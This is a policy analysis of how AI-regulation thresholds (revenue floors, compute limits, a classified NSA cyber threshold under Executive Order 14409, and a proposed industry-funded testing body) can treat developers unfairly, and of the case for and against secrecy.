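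A developer may complain that the regulator decided without a hearing, before the developer could present evidence and answer the case against it. But hearings take time, and *Legal Considerations* says the US notice-and-comment process takes from several months to several years. During that time, a developer just below the old threshold can sell a model as capable as its rival's without the duties the rival already has.

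A rule is targeted if it names a firm, or describes one so narrowly that no other fits, for reasons that wouldn't apply to another firm in the same position. Even a fair hearing can push a regulator towards a targeted rule. If one company shows that its model is harmless and the regulator moves the threshold just far enough to exempt that model, competitors are left with a rule designed around another company's product.

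### What a revenue floor fixes

Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Every covered developer has to write a safety framework, hire people to test its models and pay lawyers to read the law. If this costs $5 million a year, that is 25% of revenue for a firm earning $20 million and 0.025% for a firm earning $20 billion. The large firm may spend more because it has more models, but it is unlikely to spend a thousand times more. This is why an established company might welcome a rule that raises its rivals' costs.

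A revenue floor exempts companies below a certain size from the expensive duties. With a floor of $500 million, a fixed cost of $5 million never exceeds 1% of a covered company's revenue. California did not base that figure on a measurement of risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first added a floor of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In the same round of amendments, they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and had a state department make recommendations instead.

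The floor exempts small companies from some disclosures even when they build dangerous models. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, still requires them to report critical safety incidents and to publish a short transparency report that lists the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Only a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If a small laboratory released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it would not have to tell the public whether anyone had tested the model for that danger.

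Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, objects that a model isn't safer just because a lean start-up trained it. The legislature partly concedes this, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

Revenue can also be out of date. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's figure, so a laboratory that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would keep its lighter duties until January 2028. The law also counts affiliates' revenue. This stops a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary, but a large retailer's experimental AI unit would count as large from its first day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises this problem with thresholds based on company size, and *Out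 of Control* cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million. Few of them are likely to be affected, because a company must also train a model with more than 10^26 operations to be covered, and most will find it cheaper to license one.

New York's original test avoided some of these problems by measuring spending. It covered developers that had spent more than $5 million in compute costs on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses a $500 million revenue threshold, as California does. This change exempts a laboratory that has spent $2 billion on compute and sold nothing, even though it can afford to write a safety framework.

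### Staying just below the line

When expensive duties begin at a single threshold, crossing it can leave a company worse off. If the threshold is $500 million in revenue and compliance costs $5 million, a company at the threshold that keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar as profit would have to grow to $525 million to recover that cost. Economists call this a "cliff effect", and they call the resulting cluster of companies just below the threshold "bunching".

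The best-known study of bunching, *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016), uses tax records covering about 2.2 million French firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and bases its main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. In France, many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. A company that size must set up a works council, which represents staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It must also form a health and safety committee and share profits with its employees.

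The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, in proportion to *n*^(−*β*), where *n* is the number of employees. The French data followed such a curve, with *β* at about 1.8, until just below 50 employees. There were more firms than expected with 49 employees or slightly fewer, and fewer than expected with 50 to 58. Above 58, the data followed the curve again, but at a lower level. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay exactly the same size the next year (12%) than firms with 47 (4%).

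Garicano and colleagues inferred the cost of the laws from how far the curve had dropped. In their model, if the laws multiply the cost of each worker by *τ*, the number of firms of any given size above the gap is multiplied by *τ*^(−(*β*−1)/(1−*θ*)), where *θ* describes how output grows as a manager adds workers. With *θ* at 0.8, the exponent is −4. They estimated *τ* at 1.023, which is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and leaves about 9% fewer firms at each of those sizes. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most and small firms gained. The calculation leaves out any wider benefits of the laws to society.

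Later work suggests that firms may have been under-reporting their workforce rather than keeping it at 49. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from payroll records, which are hard to manipulate, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Under-reporting seems to have helped firms avoid having a works council, because the share of firms with one rose from about 25% to 60% where the *declared* workforce passed 49.

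Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating explained much, since France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also got similar cost estimates from payroll data, because the estimates depend mainly on the drop above the gap rather than on the spike. So some of their result may still hold. But the estimate of 3.4% of GDP assumes that firms above the line obeyed the laws, and Askenazy and colleagues found that many did not.

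The French figures can't be applied to AI because the labour laws cost a firm more with each worker it hires, while much of the cost of AI compliance is fixed. In Garicano and colleagues' model, a purely fixed cost produces a cluster of firms just below the threshold and a gap just above it, but no lasting drop in the number of larger firms. There are also too few frontier developers for a cluster to be visible in a chart.

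Like other firms, AI developers respond to a threshold in whichever way costs them least. A fast-growing AI company is unlikely to hold down its revenue to save $5 million, but trimming a training run is much easier. Suppose a developer cuts a planned run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 to stay below 10^26, giving up about 6% of its compute. According to the formula Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, the model would lose about 0.01 in capability (0.168 × ln 1.06), which better algorithms would make up in 12 days. Under-reporting compute may be easier still if the regulator relies on a figure that only the developer can calculate.

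### Who gains and who loses

Either lowering or raising a threshold may be right, but different companies will complain about each change. Lowering it puts new costs on smaller developers trying to catch up, while raising it leaves incumbents with duties their challengers no longer have.

Open-weight developers publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. If a new threshold applies to a model after its release, a company that keeps the model on its own servers can still add safeguards or withdraw it. An open-weight developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it couldn't meet a duty to control how they are used.

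Crossing the EU's threshold also adds more work for open developers than for closed ones. Open developers below the threshold may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, from writing documentation for companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they lose these exemptions once a model counts as posing systemic risk. Closed developers have these duties even below the threshold.

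Whether a firm that modifies another company's model counts as a provider can depend on how much compute went into the original. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original's compute. Suppose a firm uses 10^25 operations to modify a model. If the original took 2 × 10^25, the firm has used half as much and becomes a provider. If the original took 6 × 10^25, the firm has used only a sixth as much and does not become a provider, though the resulting model is probably more powerful.

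That result can reverse if the original developer keeps its compute secret. When a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. The modifier's limit is then about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the firm that modified the larger model becomes a provider. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, along with a cost of more than $10 million, which a modifier could have checked against its own records.

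The newer US state laws are less precise about modification. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but it is unclear whether a company that heavily retrains such a model is covered. *Out of Control* reads California's SB 53 as exempting companies that do this, though one of its readers pointed out that the law's compute count includes the original training run. *Out of Control* probably has the better argument, because the statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", but a company would want to know whether it is covered before it pays for the retraining.

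Foreign developers face the same EU threshold as European ones, but they must also appoint a representative in the EU. This is reasonable because the regulator needs someone within reach, though it adds a fixed cost for small laboratories. The greater risk to foreign developers is that a government will raise a threshold just far enough to exempt its own developers. Such a rule doesn't have to mention nationality, and foreign developers are more exposed to it because they have no local voters to take up their case.

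### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some of these problems arise because the law has to decide what counts as a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI apply to large developers instead of particular models. Its sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

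Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is getting harder to define. A regulator must decide whether to count the computation that generates synthetic training data, or the part of a failed run that the developer repeats. If a covered model designs a more efficient architecture, the regulator must also decide whether a model built with that architecture, using less compute, is covered too. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities has a worse defect, because it gives developers a reason not to look for them. Spending is easier for legislators to follow, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the group of companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models do.

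Ball and Ramakrishnan also think many of the risks come from the company as a whole rather than from a single model. A developer may fail to protect an algorithmic secret from foreign spies or notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one. They compare AI to banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. They contrast it with drugs, which regulators approve one at a time and which don't usually become riskier after they leave the factory.

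The proposal does well on two aspects of fairness, warning and proportion. A company knows its own budget, so it can tell when it is approaching the threshold, and $5 million is at most 0.5% of what a developer above the threshold spends. The threshold counts only AI spending, so it also excludes a retailer with a small experimental AI unit.

One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms. Their reply is convincing on corporate structure but less convincing on accounting, since a company spending just over $1 billion could relabel some of its research as product development.

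The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would then not be enough by itself, and admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They maintain that the largest developers would still need special rules, and suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. The objection has grown stronger since they wrote. If the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling as fast as Roodman and Bye found, developers that spend less than $1 billion will soon have models that would have alarmed regulators in 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is a good way to choose which companies to supervise closely, but it can't be the only test of whether a model is safe to release.

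### Models that already exist

A changed threshold affects developers at different stages of their work. Suppose a regulator lowers a compute threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations. One developer released a model of 5 × 10^25 last year, another is halfway through training one, and a third is still planning. The developer still planning can decide whether the model is worth the extra cost. The one halfway through training has already spent much of its money, but it can still prepare the tests it must run before release. The developer that released its model last year can no longer do either.

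Whether a changed threshold is unfair depends on the duty it imposes. A developer still selling a model can start reporting incidents or run new tests on it, but can't document training data it no longer has. EU guidance makes some allowance for this. According to the certification company Nemko, developers of models released before 2 August 2025 don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn content where that is impossible, but they must explain why it is.

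The EU AI Act's *Article 111* also gives developers of those models until 2 August 2027 to comply, while the duties have applied to newer models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could fine developers of the newer models only from August 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* calls the later deadline sensible because compliance takes significant work.

Such an exemption can protect incumbents, because only companies that were already in the market have old models to exempt. If two developers offer equally capable models, one released in July 2025 and the other in September 2025, the first developer avoids compliance costs for two years that the second must pay from the start. The advantage is largest for a company that depends on one established product. It is small for a company that also sells newer models, since that company has to build a compliance team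 anyway. Two years may also be most of a model's commercial life, which would make the exemption effectively permanent.

The EU's rule on modification makes this worse. A model remains the same model when its original developer continues to train it, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. An outside firm that does the same work can become the provider of a new model. If the Commission applies that reading to Article 111, a developer could greatly improve a model from before August 2025 and keep the later deadline, while an outside firm making the same improvement would have to comply at once. The difference could matter a good deal because reasoning models gain much of their ability after pretraining.

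US chemicals law makes a similar distinction. *Legal Considerations* explains that a manufacturer needs a licence for a "new" chemical, meaning one that is not on a list of substances already made in the country. The paper suggests that AI law could likewise concentrate on unfamiliar models and release them from the frontier category once regulators understand their risks. Regulators' understanding of a model is a better reason for an exemption than its age, because a model can be on the market for years without anyone testing it properly.

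A regulator could limit the advantage by exempting existing models only from duties their developers can't meet, and by ending the exemption when anyone, including the original developer, substantially improves the model. If the regulator announces in January that new duties will apply to models released after June, some developers will rush to release in May with less testing than they had planned. Setting the cut-off at the date of the announcement prevents this, but gives no warning to developers who are about to release.

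### When unequal risk justifies unequal treatment

Suppose a test costs $5 million and might prevent an accident causing $1 billion in damage, the amount at which SB 53 treats a loss as catastrophic. The test is worth its cost if it cuts the probability of the accident by at least half a percentage point. The developer's revenue doesn't affect this calculation, so the test is as worthwhile for a start-up as for a giant if their models pose the same risk.

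Risk doesn't justify exempting developers below a revenue floor unless small companies have safer models. The exemption can be justified for paperwork that prevents little harm, where driving a competitor out of the market would be the greater loss. If a start-up's model has shown a dangerous ability, helping the company pay for testing would be better than exempting it. The government could run the test itself and charge every developer 0.1% of revenue, or $20,000 for a firm earning $20 million and $20 million for one earning $20 billion.

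Other differences do affect risk. Stricter testing before an open-weight release is fair because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. The number of users matters for harms that grow with use, such as a fault that corrupts business records. It matters much less for biological weapons, because one malicious user is enough to cause the harm. In each case the regulator should be able to justify the difference with evidence about the model, gathered in the same way for every developer, and not just by the kind of company that made it.

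The same evidence helps assess a developer's claim that the regulator has targeted it. If the regulator would not have designated a rival with the same test results, the developer has a good complaint of unequal treatment. But if the model is dangerous, the remedy is to designate the rival's model as well.

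## What happened when the United States classified its threshold?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns AI models that are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, decides how good a model must be before the government seeks early access to it. Both the test and the threshold are classified, so the public can't tell what the threshold is or whether it has changed.

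### The order's text

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, other military officials. The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

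The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Under the order, this period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer than the 30 days described in many news reports.

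Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

The duty to "maintain" the process is in effect a power to update it. If new models make the test too easy, the agencies can replace it and the Director can move the threshold the same day, because most of the usual checks are left out. Even South Korea's government, which must give notice of a draft decree, can't act that fast.

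| Usual check on a regulator | Under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|
| Notice of a proposed change | None |
| Comments from those affected | Developers help design the voluntary framework, but only officials have a stated role in setting the threshold |
| Factors the regulator must weigh | Advanced cyber capabilities, with no further guidance |
| Published reasons | None; agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
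| Regular review | No timetable |
| Independent testing | None |
| Legislative veto | None, though Congress could pass a law |
| Appeal | None |

*Checks on the power to set and change the threshold for a covered frontier model.*

The remaining protection is that developers may decline to take part, so a company that considers the threshold unfair could release its model without an appeal or anyone's permission. This protection weakens if companies fear that the government will punish them for refusing, and events in June 2026 gave them reason to fear this.

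### The June restrictions

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had breakthrough hacking abilities. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the company's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public. But it took both models off the market for everyone. Anthropic made them available again after working with the government to strengthen the models' security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

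Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report that on 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day.

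In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) saw the treatment of OpenAI as an answer to whether the government had singled out Anthropic. The answer is only partial, because Anthropic had to withdraw models it was already selling, while OpenAI agreed to delay a launch. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, or OpenAI may have learned from what happened to Anthropic. Choosing between these explanations would require results for both companies' models on the same test, and no such results are public.

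### A framework shown by invitation

The government imposed the June restrictions before the framework existed. In early July officials were still negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that the White House announced on 3 August that it had met its 1 August deadline. The next day officials went through the final text with invited companies. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory.

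Accounts differ on which companies the administration consulted. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that it had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Forlini's sources said "a variety of smaller companies" attended the meeting with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. The administration probably did not exclude every smaller company, but a small developer needed an invitation to learn the rules.

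People briefed on the text told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The text doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

This reported definition doesn't match the order's. The order makes coverage depend on a cyber threshold that the NSA's Director determines, and it doesn't distinguish between closed and open models. An open-weight model that scores above the threshold would therefore be covered under the order's definition but not the framework's. Outsiders can't tell how officials reconcile the two.

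### The exemption for open models

The White House hasn't explained why it left open-weight models out. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. Users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, which makes a safety review of little use, and an exemption might encourage American companies to build open models that compete with China's. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has expressed strong interest in that goal.

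The point about safeguards equally supports the opposite conclusion, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model after release. A review could measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The industrial argument is more coherent, but it is a reason to favour one group of developers, not evidence that their models are safer.

Open developers may not benefit. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models because they look "government-approved". However, companies catching up with the leaders might gain from facing fewer hurdles. Which effect is stronger will depend on the customer, since a bank may value a government review more than a start-up choosing the cheapest model would.

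The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told Axios that it could give their developers a boost (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In the same article, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied that a voluntary arrangement for cooperation before release "was never going to be the right tool" for such models. He is right that a Chinese company is unlikely to send the NSA its unreleased model, but that doesn't explain the exemption for American open models, whose developers might well cooperate.

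Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an advocate of open models, met the president and the commerce secretary in the week before the briefing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The meeting might have influenced the exemption, but nobody has shown that it did. The administration had its own reason to want strong American open models, and a meeting followed by a favourable rule isn't enough to show capture by Carpenter and Moss's tests.

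### Requests for the text

Members of Congress objected soon after the briefing. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Several senators wrote to ask for critical information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency where the public can see and question it.

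On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent the president a letter asking for the framework to be published. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could distort the market and "enable regulatory capture". They accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold parts of it for confidentiality or national security.

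The non-profit Protect Democracy had already requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records. It also asked for the terms of participation and the legal authority for the scheme. On 1 September it sued four agencies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), alleging that the government was applying the framework in secret and under unknown legal authority.

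On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

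The government cited exemptions for classified material, material that another statute protects, and internal government communications. The first and third are hard to reconcile with what officials said and did in August. When Axios asked about the framework that month, an official replied that being unclassified didn't mean the government was "going to broadcast them to everyone", which suggests that the document wasn't classified then. Officials had also shown a draft to three companies and the final text to more, so it was no longer purely internal. The government may have classified all or part of the document since, but it hasn't said so publicly.

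### Where things stood in December

By early December the administration was putting its public effort into a separate agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed a voluntary accord that he called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results.

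The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

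The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls work, including controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord gives them no role in judging whether the NSA set its threshold in the right place or treated two companies' models alike, so they will not provide the checks missing from the order.

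### What needs to be secret?

The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked why the framework was private. A defender of secrecy could argue that a public test of cyber skills would show adversaries what the United States measures and let developers train their models to pass it. The strength of these arguments depends on whether the government is hiding the test questions, the threshold or the procedure.

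The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A realistic cyber test may include working attacks on software that people still use, and publishing them would help criminals. Developers who knew the questions could also manipulate the result to stay below the threshold. Suppose the test has 100 questions, the threshold is 60, and a model can answer 70 correctly. A developer that knew the questions could train the model to fail 11 of them. The model's score would drop to 59, but its hacking skill would barely change. A developer that didn't know the questions would have to make the model worse at hacking in general, so the lower score would be accurate.

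In a voluntary scheme, however, a developer can avoid review by declining to take part, so it doesn't need to cheat. The argument about training to the test therefore matters most if participation is not really voluntary.

Hiding the threshold is harder to justify. An adversary that learned that coverage starts at 60 tasks out of 100 would gain little without seeing the tasks. It might look for models just below the threshold, assuming that nobody in government has examined them, but it could test those models itself.

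Large developers can work out a secret threshold much more easily than small ones, because the order lets developers ask about each of their models. Suppose four of a company's models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on its own hacking test, and the government tells it that only the last two are covered. If the government's test ranks models similarly, the company now knows that the threshold corresponds to a score between 50 and 60. A start-up with one model learns only which side of the threshold that model is on. After several releases, the leading companies will have a fair idea of the threshold that newcomers lack.

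Secrecy also hides evidence that could reveal capture. If a company with a model at 70 complained and the Director raised a published threshold from 60 to 75 a month later, rivals, journalists and Congress would question the change. Under the order, most of them would never learn of it. Secrecy hurts an honest Director too, who couldn't use the test results to answer an accusation of favouritism even if the model at 70 was harmless and the change was justified.

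The case for secrecy is weakest for the procedure, which covers matters such as who reviews a model, what the developer must provide, how long the review lasts and how the government chooses trusted partners. The order already makes some of this public, including the 30-day limit, and Axios has reported more. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who uses it, and employees have limited access. The location of the secure environment might help a thief, but the rest would be of little use to a foreign government.

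Seeing the framework would help a competitor considerably in planning a launch. Suppose two companies each want to give trusted partners a new model on 1 March, after a full 30-day review. The company that has read the framework knows that it needs logs and a secure environment by 30 January. The other may learn of these requirements only when it contacts the government, and may have to postpone its launch. Stan (2026) warns about this kind of advantage for incumbents in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

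The advantage is probably modest so far, because the rules seem vague even to those who have seen them. Sources told Axios in September that it was still unclear how a company should approach the government or who would review its models. But when rules are vague, it helps to know an official who can explain them, and the companies that commented on the draft are more likely to know one.

A secret procedure may also undermine the government's aim of seeing powerful models early. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies that haven't seen the framework may know too little about it to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for lawmakers, had warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. It also mentioned a drawback of joining, since officials may ask probing questions about a model's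 design and training data.

Even if the government published the threshold and the procedure, that would not show whether it treats similar models alike. Checking this would require comparing how different models scored and what the government did about each. The public can't do this without seeing sensitive results, but an independent body with security clearance could.

### The proposal for outside assessors

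The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticises the order, which it reads as having the Director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and make the final decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the NSA is assigned to catch mistakes. If the NSA's testers failed to draw out a model's abilities, the people best placed to notice would be those who had designed the test.

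The order's wording is less definite than this criticism suggests. It clearly assigns the threshold to the Director, but for individual models it refers only to developers engaging "the Federal Government". Axios reported that officials from several agencies would take part in the reviews. But they all work for the same administration, and the order doesn't require them to publish disagreements. The European Commission also combines the two roles, but developers can challenge its decisions in court.

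The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term contracts. Their staff already work in secure facilities, so the questions could stay secret. Unlike an industry-funded regulator, they don't depend on money from AI developers, because their outside work is restricted. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

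The centres would be less independent of the government than of the industry, because they rely on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre could probably correct a technical error without much difficulty, but it might be more reluctant to report that officials had treated a politically favoured company leniently. Giving the same assessments to an inspector general or a congressional committee would help, because neither depends on the department for contracts.

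The Federation admits that another layer of review would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, staff and facilities. The time could still matter to developers. If an assessor took 10 of the 30 days, the agencies would have 20 days left for everything else. If the government added 10 days instead, every covered launch would come later, while exempt open-weight rivals could release immediately.

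The proposal also covers trusted partners, for whom no public criteria exist. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency that writes technical standards, would publish criteria based on what a partner does, so that a hospital network or a power company could see whether it qualified for early access. Publishing these criteria would give adversaries very little information, and the government could do it without publishing anything about the test.

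### Is it licensing in practice?

Critics with very different politics say the administration has created a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to one, though no single step does. It says the government now determines the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the model can be released to the public, without explicit authority from Congress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

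The argument rests on what companies learned in June, when the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 without being ordered to, because a request from an agency with that power is difficult to refuse. On 30 June, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the intelligence firm Stratfor, was already describing the change as a move toward licensing.

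The administration's answer is the clause in the order that rules out a mandatory licence. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* correctly reads the order as requiring neither licences nor safety tests and giving the government no power to stop a launch. But the clause limits only what officials may do under Section 3, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic under a separate power. The government's overall control over releases can therefore be compulsory even though the order is voluntary.

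Whether "licensing" is the right word depends on what would happen to a company that released a covered model without offering it for review. The release would be legal under the order, as it would not be under a licensing law, but the company would have to guess whether export controls would follow. The known restrictions, on Anthropic and OpenAI, both date from before the government finished the framework, so they show what officials were willing to do in June but not how they have behaved since. The officials may also have been right about the danger. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

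An informal system can be worse for a developer than an open one. A licensing law would normally set out the conditions for approval, and a company that met them could challenge a refusal, whereas an informal request sets no conditions and gives a company that complies no decision to appeal. This leaves more room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress points to the administration's legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts and worries that officials could hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through. It offers no proof that this has happened. It also suggests that a government could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other.

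The think tank would still let the government stop a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author, noted in mid-October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Under the proposed law, the test questions could stay classified, but the government would have to disclose that it had restricted a model, and the company could ask a judge to examine the evidence.

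## Should a body funded by the industry write the tests?

Executive Order 14409 leaves the choice of test to government officials. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed giving that choice to a new non-governmental body funded mostly by AI companies. Companies that might want to stay below a threshold would then fund the people who set it.

### Hassabis's proposal

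In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an AI body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under federal oversight. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and a model that met certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever the developer's nationality and whether or not the model is open. Start-ups and academics with weaker models would be exempt.

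At first, Frontier Labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and could look for signs of deception. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would then control the thresholds for both covering a developer and releasing a model.

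Hassabis wants the body to update its safety tests "perhaps quarterly to start" and replace saturated benchmarks. It would at first develop the tests in consultation with the frontier labs. Eventually it should have enough expertise to write held-out tests, whose questions the labs never see. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that most board members should be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Industry, government and the open-source community would also have seats.

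A developer could influence the threshold at several points in this design.

| Part of the proposal | What a developer could do | Protection Hassabis offers |
|---|---|---|
| Funding mostly from industry | Pay less, or pay late, when it dislikes the tests | None specified |
| Board | Promote sympathetic experts for the independent seats | A majority of independent members |
| Benchmarks that define a frontier model | Argue for tests on which its own model does badly | The body makes the final choice |
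| Consultation on safety tests | Learn what the tests contain and criticise the inconvenient ones | Held-out tests, at a later date |
| Quarterly updates | Reopen the argument four times a year | None specified |
| Voluntary review | Withhold a model until the tests suit it | A mandatory system, at a later date |
| Recruitment of technical staff | Lend its own employees, or hire the body's staff afterwards | None specified |

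*Where a developer could influence the threshold under Hassabis's proposal.*

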